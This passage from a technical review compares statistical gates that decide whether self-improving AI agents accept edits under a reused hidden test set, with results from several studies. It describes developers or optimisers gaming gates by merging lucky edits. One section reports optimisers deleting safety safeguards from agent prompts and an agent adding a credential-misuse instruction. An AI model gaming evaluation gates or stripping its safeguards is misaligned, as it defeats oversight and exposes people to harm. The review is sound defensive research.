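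Testing K candidates per round also raises the smallest detectable improvement, and the increase grows with every acceptance because each acceptance multiplies the number of histories by K. With eight candidates per round instead of one, the smallest detectable improvement is 2.7 points rather than 2.3 in round 1, and 5.7 rather than 4.9 in round 50 after three acceptances. A developer can avoid this increase by using development data to choose one of the eight and sending only that one to the gate, so K is 1.

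REUSE favors runs with few acceptances. By round 50, it requires less evidence than an equal division over the whole tree if the gate has accepted eight candidates or fewer, but more if it has accepted nine.

### How much of this cost is unavoidable?

A gate could be less strict if it were only used with well-behaved developers. Sun and colleagues ask how lenient it can be if the developer may be trying to game it. They consider threshold gates, which divide the measured gain by its estimated chance error and accept if the result exceeds √(2λ), where λ can depend on the round and on the number of acceptances.

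Before the first acceptance, λ has to grow at least about as fast as ln(tK), because the luckiest of tK independent worthless candidates will typically have a measured gain of about √(2 ln(tK)) times the chance error. A threshold that stays below this by a fixed factor will eventually accept a worthless candidate.

After p acceptances, λ has to be about p · ln(Kt/p). The proof constructs a developer who sees only decisions and has a large supply of neutral changes, which help on some tasks and hurt equally on others:

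1. The developer combines each neutral change with a small real improvement. The size of the improvement is chosen so that the gate accepts only if the neutral part happens to do well on the hidden tasks.
2. Every such acceptance is correct, because the candidate really is better. But it also tells the developer that this neutral change is lucky on this test set.
3. After p acceptances, the developer submits a candidate that adds a second dose of all p lucky changes and no real improvement.

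Combining p worthless changes multiplies the lucky gain by p but the chance error by only about √p. If each change's lucky gain is a times its chance error, the combination's is about a√p times its own, so a gate that hasn't become much stricter accepts the worthless combination. The earlier trick of merging lucky edits can therefore work even against a gate that never reveals a score.

Raising λ by a fixed amount after each acceptance isn't enough either. In a longer run, the developer can wait for luckier changes, so the increase needed per acceptance grows with t/p. REUSE raises its requirement by at most about ln(eKt/p) per acceptance, where e is 2.718. This matches the lower bound to first order, so in a long run no threshold gate can do much better against a developer who waits this way.

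The result is weaker for the gates in use today. The construction gives each task a score between 0 and 1 rather than a pass or a fail, and it assumes many acceptances and a very large test set. REUSE's exact sign test also isn't strictly a threshold gate. For these reasons, Sun and colleagues don't claim the bound for every pass/fail rule. The opponent also has to know which of its changes are neutral, information an ordinary optimiser doesn't have. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when their research agents received one bit per submission.

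### Getting some of the budget back

Feng and colleagues try to make the equal division over the tree less wasteful without losing the guarantee. They study medical software, where a new test set for every small update may be unaffordable.

The first improvement is to recycle the error budget. When the gate accepts a candidate, later tests can use the share of the budget assigned to that candidate's test. This is safe because the guarantee limits only the chance that the run contains at least one false acceptance. If the accepted candidate is a real improvement, its test could not have produced a false acceptance, so its share was never needed. Otherwise, the run already contains a false acceptance, and further ones don't affect the guarantee.

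REUSE doesn't recycle shares, but this scheme could start with its shares. Suppose the gate accepts a candidate in round 1 of the running example and passes the whole share to round 2. The allowance in round 2 rises from 0.14% to 1.4%, and the smallest detectable improvement falls from 2.7 to 2.2 points. An acceptance would no longer make the next decision stricter, but it would still make later ones stricter once the recycled share was used up.

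The second improvement uses the similarity between candidates. If several rejected candidates in a row made nearly the same predictions, the union bound counts nearly the same chance of a lucky pass several times. Feng and colleagues calculate the combined chance from the correlations between the candidates tested since the last acceptance. Their most powerful procedure also asks the developer to register a plan of hypothetical updates in advance. The closer the real candidates stay to this plan, the smaller the correction. If the developer followed the plan exactly, the number of comparisons would grow in proportion to T, not 2ᵀ.

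They tested the procedures in two simulations, measuring performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the first simulation, the starting model was already the best possible, so every modification was unacceptable. A simulated developer made 50 attempts to overfit a test set of 100 observations, guided only by the gate's decisions. A gate that ran each test at the 10% level approved at least one bad modification in 75% of the runs. By the end, its approvals implied that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Some of these errors would have occurred even without adaptation, because 50 tests at the 10% level give many chances for a false approval. All the corrected procedures kept the probability of approving any bad modification during a run at 10%.

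In the second simulation, the developer kept retraining a model on new data, so most modifications were good. The gate made up to 15 decisions on 800 observations:

| Procedure | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal division over the tree | 2 |
| With recycling | 4.5 |
| With recycling and correlations between tested candidates | 5 |
| With recycling and a registered plan | 5.5 |

Recycling accounts for most of the gain and is the easiest of the three to add to a gate. The final model reached an average AUC of 0.80 with the registered plan and 0.75 with equal division. The ranking was the same when Feng and colleagues used 500 intensive-care admissions to judge updates to a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. The differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

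A more radical way to save budget is to stop counting histories and assume a limit on how much reuse can inflate results. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let the user choose this limit, β, which applies to the expected result on a task the gate has used before. The gate then raises its requirement according to β and the probability that each task is a repeat. On the paper's scale, a β of 0.005 corresponds to 1 percentage point of improvement, however many candidates the gate has already accepted.

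This needs a much smaller test set than REUSE in a long run, but the guarantee holds only if β is large enough, which can't be checked on the reused test set. In the earlier example of merging the edits that happened to score well, a worthless candidate had an average measured gain of 2.8 points after ten up-or-down answers, so a β of 0.005 would have been far too small.

### The REUSE trial

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other gates on a real but fairly simple task, predicting whether a patch of forest belongs to the most common of the seven classes in the Covertype dataset. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine learning pipeline, such as a different learning rate or set of input features. The hidden test set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers ran each gate 30 times at each size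 and estimated the true improvements on another 50,000 examples that no gate used.

Five of the gates accepted whichever candidate had the largest positive gain on the hidden set. Of these, the greedy and SICA-style gates always edited the incumbent, and the SICA-style gate also showed the proposer the best earlier versions. The DGM-style, elite and niche-elite gates could edit an earlier version instead. Two other gates used a version of McNemar's test. The PACE-style gate tested every candidate at 5%, and the Bonferroni gate divided the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons. Every gate except REUSE showed the proposer scores on the hidden set.

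With 2,000 hidden examples, the results were:

| Gate | False / all acceptances | Final true improvement | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75 / 390 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| SICA-style | 72 / 370 | 6.36 | 0.34 |
| DGM-style | 34 / 193 | 3.89 | 0.06 |
| Elite | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Niche-elite | 71 / 370 | 6.46 | 0.40 |
| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
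| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

With 10,000, they were:

| Gate | False / all acceptances | Final true improvement | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 71 / 426 | 7.19 points | 0.15 points |
| SICA-style | 62 / 376 | 6.56 | 0.14 |
| DGM-style | 18 / 217 | 4.03 | 0.01 |
| Elite | 59 / 410 | 6.85 | 0.16 |
| Niche-elite | 44 / 373 | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| PACE-style | 3 / 243 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni | 0 / 194 | 6.90 | 0.10 |
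| REUSE | 0 / 177 | 7.19 | 0.06 |

With 2,000 examples, nearly one in five of the greedy gate's acceptances was false, and each of its 30 runs had at least one false acceptance. But the damage was slight. The worst false acceptance lost 0.89 points, the final systems were as good as REUSE's, and the hidden set overstated their improvement by only 0.43 points out of more than 7. A developer who has to justify each accepted change would still have had reason to prefer REUSE here, but one who cares only about the final system would not.

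The count of false acceptances is approximate. If two versions differ on 5% of the 50,000 check examples, the chance error in the estimated improvement is about 0.1 points, so some changes with improvements close to zero are probably misclassified. REUSE's count of zero seems unaffected, since its smallest accepted improvement was 1.2 points with 2,000 hidden examples and 0.34 with 10,000. But the case for its 5% guarantee depends on the proof, because 30 runs without a false acceptance are weak evidence. A gate with a 9.5% chance of at least one false acceptance per run would still have a 5% chance of producing 30 such runs.

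#### What made REUSE better?

The Bonferroni gate had no false acceptances at either size, even though it revealed scores and corrected only for the number of comparisons, not for adaptive reuse. That correction was enough in these runs, so it is hard to accept Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the results as evidence that correcting for adaptive reuse matters. The results don't separate the effect of adaptive reuse from the effect of testing many candidates.

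REUSE made much more progress than the Bonferroni gate with 2,000 examples. It gives early decisions more of the error budget, which may have helped but can't explain the difference on its own. With one candidate, its first test has a tolerance of 0.625%, 200 times the Bonferroni gate's 0.003%. Sun and colleagues also ran a variant of REUSE that had the same early advantage but sent one candidate to the hidden set in every round. It accepted only 1.0 candidates per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the Bonferroni gate. By the rule's arithmetic, the variant is more lenient than the Bonferroni gate only up to round 19 if it has accepted nothing, and only up to round 5 after one acceptance.

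The main version of REUSE used the hidden set far less often. Its proposer worked on each draft using 20,000 development examples and submitted only those that did well there. In a separate check with ten new runs and 2,000 hidden examples, it queried the hidden set about four times per run and had about three candidates accepted. Only these queries counted as rounds, so the error allowance stayed fairly large. The accepted drafts also brought larger improvements, about 2.2 points each in the main trial, compared with 0.5 for the greedy gate. The reuse budget favours this strategy, which probably explains most of the progress. The Bonferroni gate might have done much better with the same drafts.

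A few exceptional runs also raised REUSE's average. With 2,000 examples, four of its 30 runs gained more than 9 points, while no run of any other gate gained more than 7.44. Without those four, REUSE's average gain would have been about 6.5 points.

Screening on so much development data may also have left few bad candidates for the gate to reject. To check this, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and submitted every draft that scored better than the incumbent on it. Over ten runs with 10,000 hidden examples, REUSE accepted 47 candidates, none of them falsely, and rejected all nine that were no better than the incumbent. When they removed the hidden test and accepted every submission, six acceptances were false. The gate is therefore useful when the screening is poor. They also tried 11 ways of dividing the error budget, and none of the 317 resulting acceptances was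 false.

The stored lower bounds were cautious. With 2,000 examples, adding up the bounds for the separate acceptances guaranteed an average total improvement of only 0.92 points, while the true figure was 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one guaranteed 3.10 points, because it requires only one margin for error instead of one per acceptance. This comparison requires its own error budget, which was another 5% in the trial.

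None of these experiments measures how much harm adaptive reuse does. Measuring it would take two sets of runs with the same proposer, the same screening and the same tolerance at every step. One set would reuse its hidden examples, and the other would draw new ones for each decision. Covertype's 581,012 examples would have been more than enough for both sets at four queries per run.

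## Which kind of error should a long-running gate control?

REUSE limits the chance that a run contains even one false acceptance. Other gates for self-improving agents have targets that are easier to meet. The difference is small for one decision but large over 200 decisions.

### Three targets over 200 decisions

A per-decision target limits the probability that the gate accepts a given worthless candidate. A run-wide target limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false acceptance in the run. A false-share target limits the false discovery rate, which is the average proportion of acceptances that are false, counting a run with no acceptances as zero.

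The table sets each target at 5% and assumes new tasks for every decision, so adaptive reuse does not affect the results. In one run, all 200 candidates are worthless. In the other, 150 are worthless, and the gate accepts 40 of the 50 good ones.

| Target (5%) | 200 worthless candidates | 150 worthless, 40 good ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Per decision | up to 10 false acceptances on average | up to 7.5 on average, or 16% of acceptances |
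| Run-wide | none in at least 95% of runs | none in at least 95% of runs |
| False share | none in at least 95% of runs | about 2 on average |

If every candidate is worthless, any acceptance makes the false share 100%, so the last two targets are equivalent. They differ once the gate accepts some good candidates.

The right target depends mainly on whether the developer can undo a bad acceptance. A per-decision target is enough if someone will recheck each accepted prompt edit on new tasks and can easily revert it. A run-wide target suits changes where even one mistake is unacceptable, such as updates to medical software whose output doctors act on the same day. A false-share target suits a long series of small, reversible changes. It doesn't account for how bad each false acceptance is, so accepting one disastrous change along with 39 good ones gives a false share of only 2.5%.

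Undoing a change also gets harder with time. Later edits build on the accepted version, and the developer usually doesn't know which acceptance was false. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an old checkpoint doesn't recover the resources used or the opportunities a different search would have found.

### Evidence as winnings

The sign test is valid only if the gate fixes the number of tasks in advance. A gate that checks the result after every task, and accepts as soon as it seems good enough, gives a worthless candidate many chances to pass by luck. E-values remain valid even if the gate checks and stops this way.

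An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is no improvement. One way to get an e-value is to track a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each task on which the two versions differ, stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. The gambler can expect a profit only if the candidate's true win rate on these tasks is above one half, because otherwise the average multiplier is at most 1 whatever the stake.

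If the candidate is worthless, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. Choosing when to quit can't make a fair game profitable on average, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability p, the average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. A gate can therefore check the wealth after every task and accept at 20, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a worthless candidate.

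### How PACE works

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, applies this bet to one candidate at a time:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the next problem. Skip the problem if both pass or both fail.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if it loses.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20.
5. Reject it if the problems run out first.

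Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. A loss halves the wealth, and it takes nearly two wins to recover.

A stake of 50% works well only for large improvements. The wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks where the versions differ, which in the running example means a true improvement of 2.6 points. With 113 wins and 87 losses, just enough to pass the sign test, the wealth would end at about one two-millionth of a unit unless early wins had already taken it to 20. A smaller stake helps, but allowing early stopping still raises the number of wins required. Even with a stake of 18%, which is close to ideal here, the candidate needs 118 wins out of 200 to finish above 20, compared with 113 to pass the sign test.

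#### The experiments

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models, with the same 40 mathematics problems in every round. A separate set of 120 problems, which no gate used, showed whether each accepted edit had helped. In the controlled setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, so each run offered one large improvement among many useless edits. The other setting had no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly.

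| Setting and model size | Greedy gate: acceptances per run | Greedy gate: false share | PACE: acceptances per run | PACE: false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Controlled, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 0% |
| No real gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No real gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No real gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0% |

Each model had three runs in this setting, so 0.3 acceptances per run means one acceptance in total. The 33% false share is an average over those three runs, which means that this one acceptance was false. PACE therefore made two acceptances where no real gain existed, both of them false, while the greedy gate made well over a hundred.

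The edits that the greedy gate accepted lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. In the controlled setting with the 3B model, the greedy gate's final gain averaged 54 points, compared with 74 for PACE, because it accepted harmful edits in some runs. The exact shares of false acceptances are uncertain because an edit with no measured effect counts as false, and if two prompts differ on 10% of the 120 problems, chance moves the measured difference by about 3 points.

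A paired test on a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in the controlled setting, so most of the benefit came from requiring statistical evidence at all. PACE's betting method mainly saved time because it could stop early, and PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

### Does PACE need a correction across rounds?

ZayxShawn argues that it doesn't, because the gate tests each candidate separately at 5%. That is true only if the goal is to control the error rate for each decision, and ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover the whole run.

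Reuse weakens even the per-decision guarantee. Ville's inequality requires that a worthless candidate have at most an even chance of winning each task where its result differs from the current version's, given the results so far. That condition holds for a candidate chosen independently of the 40 problems, but not for one that earlier verdicts on them have shaped. ZayxShawn calls this "an empirical matter".

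The earlier example merged worthless edits that happened to score well. The merged candidate wins an average of 528 out of 1,000 differing tasks on the old test set, although it would win only half on new ones. A gate that stakes 8% of its wealth on each task would accept it about a third of the time. A gate with PACE's 50% stake would accept it less than 10% of the time, but would also reject most real improvements of the same size.

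The experiments can't settle the question because 40 problems are too few. To reach a wealth of 20, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is a gain of 20 points. Reusing the test set will seldom produce a gain that large by luck. It could much more easily produce a false pass on a gate with thousands of tasks that is meant to detect gains of 1 or 2 points.

ZayxShawn also tried a gate that controls the false share and found it too cautious, since it missed the planted improvement altogether in one setting. That failure probably came from the gate's particular schedule. Dividing the 5% evenly over 20 rounds would raise the required wealth from 20 to 400, which takes 15 straight wins. The planted improvement was worth about 57 points, or 23 of the 40 problems, so it would almost certainly have passed.

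### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, as Jürgen Schmidhuber defined it in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets one error target for the whole run. Before each test, it fixes the candidate and deducts that test's share from the error budget. The share is not returned if the test fails or is interrupted. If each test is valid, we can be 95% confident that all the accepted changes are real improvements.

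Run-wide control had little practical benefit in simulations of the Statistical Gödel Machine. In one, a program chose settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. A gate that accepted any gain on eight sampled problems made a false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which uses run-wide control, made none in 2,000 runs, but neither did a gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level. Both ended with a success rate of 77.7%, and the per-decision gate needed slightly fewer evaluations.

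In another simulation, whose candidates had known gains or losses, the per-decision gate made a false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs and the Statistical Gödel Machine in 0.15% to 0.20%. Nearly all of this difference came from candidates with exactly zero effect, and accepting those does no harm. When the largest available gains were small, the Statistical Gödel Machine also missed more real improvements, accepting 0.3 good candidates per run compared with 1.3 for the per-decision gate.

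The shrinking shares explain part of this loss. The tolerance is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth. The chance of accepting a small but real gain within 512 observations falls from 23.6% to 4.6%, while the per-decision gate's chance stays at 28.7%. Wu and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test would accept only 14.6% of the time at the tenth test's tolerance.

#### Drawing new samples from an old test set

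Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier. For each of two decisions, it drew 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from the same pool of 49,968. It accepted a candidate that gained 11.9 points and rejected one that lost 0.02.

New random draws make the test valid even when images reappear, but only for the narrower claim that the candidate is better on this pool. The merged candidate in the earlier example is better on the 2,000 old tasks, by 2.8 points on average, so a gate that tests only this claim would be right to accept it. New draws from an old test set are therefore no substitute for new tasks. The distinction probably made little difference in the image experiment, where the pool was large and had been used for only one earlier decision.

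### Allowances that grow with each acceptance

A false-share gate can become more lenient as it accepts more changes, because one mistake is then a smaller share of the total. Statisticians have studied this for tests that arrive one at a time. *e-GAI* (2025) traces the idea to Foster and Stine's 2008 "alpha-investing", in which each positive result adds to the analyst's error budget.

Many of these methods use p-values and assume that the tests are independent or related in a particular way, an assumption that rarely holds in practice according to *e-GAI*. Methods based on e-values don't need it. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) proves that the tests in a batch can be related in any way without raising the false share above its limit. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) gives a method with the same guarantee for tests that arrive in sequence.

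The proofs allow any dependence between e-values, but each e-value must still average at most 1 for a worthless candidate. If earlier verdicts shaped the candidate, its e-value on the old tasks can average more than 1, so the proofs don't make it safe to reuse a test set adaptively.

#### TRUST

TRUST, the gate by Gao and colleagues that raises its requirement by an assumed limit on reuse bias, targets the false share. In round t, after R acceptances, it uses an error allowance α_t and deducts α_t/(R + 1) from a total budget q. The main experiments had 30 rounds and a q of 30%, so the default deduction is 1% per round. The allowance therefore rises from 1% before any acceptance to 5% after four, and the wealth needed to pass falls from 100 to 20. A language model can raise or lower the deduction for a candidate before the test without affecting the guarantee.

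The proof is short:

1. An unacceptable candidate passes with probability at most α_t, by Ville's inequality.
2. If it passes, the run has at least R + 1 acceptances by the end, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share.
3. The average addition is therefore at most α_t/(R + 1), which is exactly the charge.
4. The charges never add up to more than q, so neither does the expected false share.

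In the main experiments, a candidate is "unacceptable" only if it loses at least 10 points, so the theorem limits such candidates to an average of 30% of acceptances. A candidate that loses 9 points counts as tolerable, and accepting a series of them could lead to the kind of decline known as bio-creep.

The experiments used a stricter measure that counted every accepted change without a gain on 300 separate test examples. They covered three benchmarks, two on answering questions and one on programming, with two language models and five runs for each combination. In each round, the gate drew up to 40 examples from a pool of 200. The table averages the results over the six combinations:

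| Gate | False share | Share of improving candidates accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.11% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding bound | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein bound | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 |

TRUST cut the share of acceptances that were false to 2.78%, from 45.59% with the greedy gate. PACE had an even lower share, even though it made no correction across rounds or for reuse of the test set. But TRUST accepted more real improvements than PACE and gained 2.4 points more. The greedy gate finished within 1.2 points of TRUST despite its many false acceptances. As in PACE's controlled experiment, the starting agents had planted weaknesses, so large gains were available.

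The Statistical Gödel Machine's poor results don't show that run-wide control is impractical. With 40 examples, the Hoeffding bound requires a measured gain of 32 points in the first round. On pass/fail tasks, an exact sign test with the same error allowance would accept a change with three wins and no losses, a gain of 7.5 points.

### What β has to cover

TRUST's proof depends on the correction β. After nine rounds that each draw 40 examples from a pool of 200, about 87% of the examples in the next draw are repeats. At the paper's setting of 0.01, β raises the acceptance threshold by 2 points when every example is a repeat. The proof assumes that the average advantage an unacceptable candidate gets from reuse does not exceed this amount in any round.

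Gao and colleagues say they don't know how to determine β from data. They tried several values on one benchmark with one model, and the false share fell from 23.3% with no correction to 10% at β = 0.01 and 0% at β = 0.03. The 10% comes from one of the five runs, in which half the acceptances were false. These comparisons also used the separate test examples. A developer with enough new data to choose β this way could use it to judge the candidates instead.

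The design of the experiment makes the assumption doubtful in early rounds. The proposer writes three candidates, scores them on 20 examples from the previous round, and sends the best one to the gate. Suppose all three are truly 10 points worse than the incumbent, each differs from it on 20% of examples, and their results are independent. The best of the three will look about 8 points better on those 20 examples than it really is. In round 2, the 20 examples make up half of all possible repeats, so the average advantage on a repeat is about 4 points, twice what β allows. This effect shrinks as the pool of used examples grows, but the proposer also sees failures from earlier rounds, and nobody has measured how much seeing them helps.

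REUSE becomes stricter after each acceptance because the acceptance reveals information about the hidden tasks to the developer, while TRUST becomes more lenient because any later mistake will be a smaller share of all acceptances. Both effects are real, but TRUST accounts for the revealed information only through a fixed β.

### How much does an easier target save?

The history counting behind REUSE also works for the other two targets and needs no β. For a per-decision target, the gate can leave out the division over rounds. For a false-share target, it can keep that division and multiply the allowance by one more than the number of acceptances, as TRUST does. The table gives the wins needed out of 200 in round 50 of the running example, after three acceptances:

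| Target (5%) | New tasks for each decision | Reused tasks, decision-only feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Per decision | 113 | 137 |
| False share | 128 | 144 |
| Run-wide | 130 | 146 |

(REUSE itself needs 147, because it spends only half of its allowance on the sign test.)

Moving from a run-wide to a per-decision target lowers the required net gain by 1.7 points with new tasks, but by only 0.9 points with reused tasks. With reused tasks, moving to the false-share target instead lowers it by 0.2 points. Most of the extra strictness therefore comes from allowing for reuse. A developer who wants a guarantee against any adaptive strategy gains little from an easier target, and would do better to reduce the number of acceptances or find new tasks.

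### Real gains that remove safeguards

All three targets define a false acceptance by the test score. Accepting a change that raises the score therefore counts as correct, even if the change damages something the tasks don't measure. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies this problem for safety rules in an agent's prompts and notes.

The agents had four overlapping safeguards against one kind of harm. The harm was using another person's login credentials in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and deleting files still in use in OpsSim, a simulated operations service. In most of the 411 runs, the proposer tried to delete one safeguard per round for eight rounds, and the gate compared the agent with and without that safeguard on 40 tasks. About a tenth of the tasks offered an opportunity for harm.

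Deleting a safeguard has almost no visible effect as long as another one still works. In AppWorld, such deletions caused new harm on 1.6% of the tasks where it was possible, compared with 42% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. The gate's decision therefore depends almost entirely on task success, while the agent loses its backup protection.

A significance test helps preserve safeguards if they don't reduce task success. Deleting safeguards in AppWorld hardly changed task success, so a deletion could pass only by luck. The greedy gate accepted 48% of these deletions, while a paired significance test accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy runs ended with an unprotected agent, and none of the six runs with the paired test did.

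The same test fails if a safeguard makes tasks harder. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per task, and following the safeguards used up those steps. The agent solved 30% of the harmless tasks with all four safeguards in place and all of them with none, so deleting a safeguard was a real improvement by the gate's standard. Across the OpsSim and AppWorld runs, the paired test accepted 46 of the 92 deletions whose expected gain was large enough to be significant, but only 9 of the other 292.

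A larger test set can make this worse because it detects smaller gains. When one safeguard lowered task success by 15 points, all six runs with 20 tasks per decision kept their protection, and all six with 40 tasks lost it. With 120 tasks, five of six runs lost protection at a cost of only 3 points. (The 120 tasks included repeats from a pool of 60, so the exact cost at which protection fails is uncertain.)

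#### Checking for harm is not enough

So and colleagues then gave the final AppWorld agents' prompts and notes to a weaker language model, Qwen3-30B, to see whether the lost safeguards mattered:

| Gate | Runs that ended unprotected | Credential misuse under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Greedy, plus 120 harm tests per version | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus harm tests with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 4% |
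| Paired significance test | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The 120 harm tests kept the agent safe under its original model but didn't preserve the backup safeguards, some of which the weaker replacement model needed. Stronger replacements showed much smaller differences. Most of the deletions were planted, so the experiments show how gates respond to such proposals, not how often real optimisers make them.

GEPA, which wrote its own edits, kept the credential rules word for word in all three runs, but in two it also added an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. The original model still followed the rules, while the weaker one misused credentials in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 attempts. Checking only that the safety text was still present would have missed this.

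So and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to stop the optimiser from editing safety text. This kept the text intact, but GEPA's added instruction suggests that it can't prevent conflicting text elsewhere. The second is the gate that removes each safeguard in turn and accepts a candidate only if the remaining ones still prevent harm. The gate protected every run, but in the three-step version of OpsSim it kept three safeguards that reduced task success, which was 35 points lower as a result. It also checks whole safeguards, not their wording, so in all three runs where a language model could rewrite the text freely, the gate let the model weaken the rule that tells the agent to verify credentials before using them.

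## When should the test set be replaced, and is splitting it better than reusing it?

A developer with 10,000 labelled tasks can test every candidate on all of them, or divide them into blocks and use a new block for each decision. Using new blocks prevents adaptive reuse, but each block is much smaller than the full set. If the developer sees only the accept-or-reject decisions, reusing the full set detects smaller improvements than splitting it does, however many decisions the developer plans.

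### One large set or many small ones

Suppose each candidate differs from the incumbent on 10% of the tasks, and the run-wide error must stay within 5%. With n tasks and an error allowance of δ for one test, the smallest detectable improvement is about

√(2d · ln(1/δ) / n),

where d is the probability that the two versions differ on a task. This is the formula of Sun and colleagues, except that the sign test gets all of δ instead of half.

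With separate blocks, T decisions share N tasks, so each decision has N/T. Every block is fresh, so the gate only has to correct for the number of tests, and δ is α/T. Putting both into the formula gives

√(2d · T · ln(T/α) / N).

With reuse, every decision has all N tasks, but the gate has to divide its error budget among the 2ᵀ − 1 comparisons that could come up in T rounds. That gives

√(2d · ln((2ᵀ − 1)/α) / N).

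If the run stops at the fifth acceptance, histories with five or more acceptances don't need to be counted. For 100 decisions, this leaves about 79 million comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. The table compares the plans for 10,000 tasks. All figures in this comparison of splitting and reuse, including those in the table, were calculated for this report and are not published results.

| Plan | Smallest detectable improvement | Wins needed if exactly 10% of tasks differ |
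|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions, new blocks of 1,000 | 3.3 points | 64 of 100 |
| 10 decisions, all tasks reused | 1.4 points | 563 of 1,000 |
| 100 decisions, new blocks of 100 | none | even 10 of 10 is too few |
| 100 decisions, all tasks reused | 3.8 points | 684 of 1,000 |
| 100 decisions, all tasks reused, stopping at the fifth acceptance | 2.1 points | 597 of 1,000 |

Splitting the test set among ten decisions leaves a tenth of the data for each, while reusing it keeps all the data for every decision and only raises the logarithm in the formula from 5.3 to 9.9.

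Blocks of 100 tasks are nearly useless. Each test has an allowance of 5%/100, or 0.05%, but a fair coin gives ten heads in ten tosses 0.098% of the time, so a candidate that won all ten of ten differing tasks would still be rejected. If a block happened to contain 11 differing tasks, a candidate could be accepted, but only by winning all 11.

### What splitting buys

Once the gate has used a block for its single decision, the developer can look at everything in it, including the scores, the failed attempts and the tasks. By the tenth decision, nine used blocks have added 9,000 tasks to the development set, whereas with reuse the developer gets only ten verdicts.

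Splitting can be better for a developer who insists on seeing scores. If the gate reused all 10,000 tasks and reported each candidate's exact net gain, each reported gain could take any of 20,001 values. The smallest detectable improvement over ten decisions would rise from 1.4 to 4.3 points, compared with 3.3 for separate blocks. Rounding the reported gains to whole points would lower the 4.3 to about 3.2.

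Before releasing a used block, the developer should check that the remaining blocks contain no near copies of its tasks. Otherwise a candidate could pass later tests with stored answers.

A compromise is to use a few large blocks and reuse each of them for several decisions. With B blocks and T/B decisions on each, the formula becomes approximately

√(2d · (T · ln 2 + B · ln(B/α)) / N).

The first term in the inner brackets doesn't depend on the number of blocks, and in a long run it is much larger than the second as long as B is small. For 100 decisions on 10,000 tasks, the results are:

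| Number of blocks | Decisions per block | Smallest detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.8 points |
| 2 | 50 | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 25 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 4.9 points |

Using two blocks instead of one raises the smallest detectable improvement by 0.1 points and gives the developer 5,000 tasks to study halfway through the run. That seems worthwhile. It is less so if the run stops at the fifth acceptance, when two blocks would raise the smallest detectable improvement from 2.1 to about 2.7 points. The gate then has far fewer histories to correct for, so the loss of data matters more.

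### Random subsamples from a larger pool

The gate could also draw a random subsample from the pool for each decision and put the tasks back afterwards, as Gao and colleagues do in TRUST. The developer doesn't know which tasks will be in the next draw, so an edit that scored well by luck on the last draw loses most of its advantage.

In the earlier example of merging lucky edits, the worthless merged candidate passed a 5% test about half the time on a reused test set. If each test instead draws its own 1,000 tasks from a pool of 10,000, the candidate passes about 7% of the time. The final draw shares, on average, 10% of its tasks with each earlier one, so about 10% of each edit's lucky gain carries over.

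That is well below half but still above 5%, and the excess grows as the developer combines more edits. After nine draws of 1,000, about 61% of the pool has appeared in at least one test. A developer who keeps adapting can gradually fit the pool, and new draws from it won't reveal this. This is why TRUST needs a correction for overlap.

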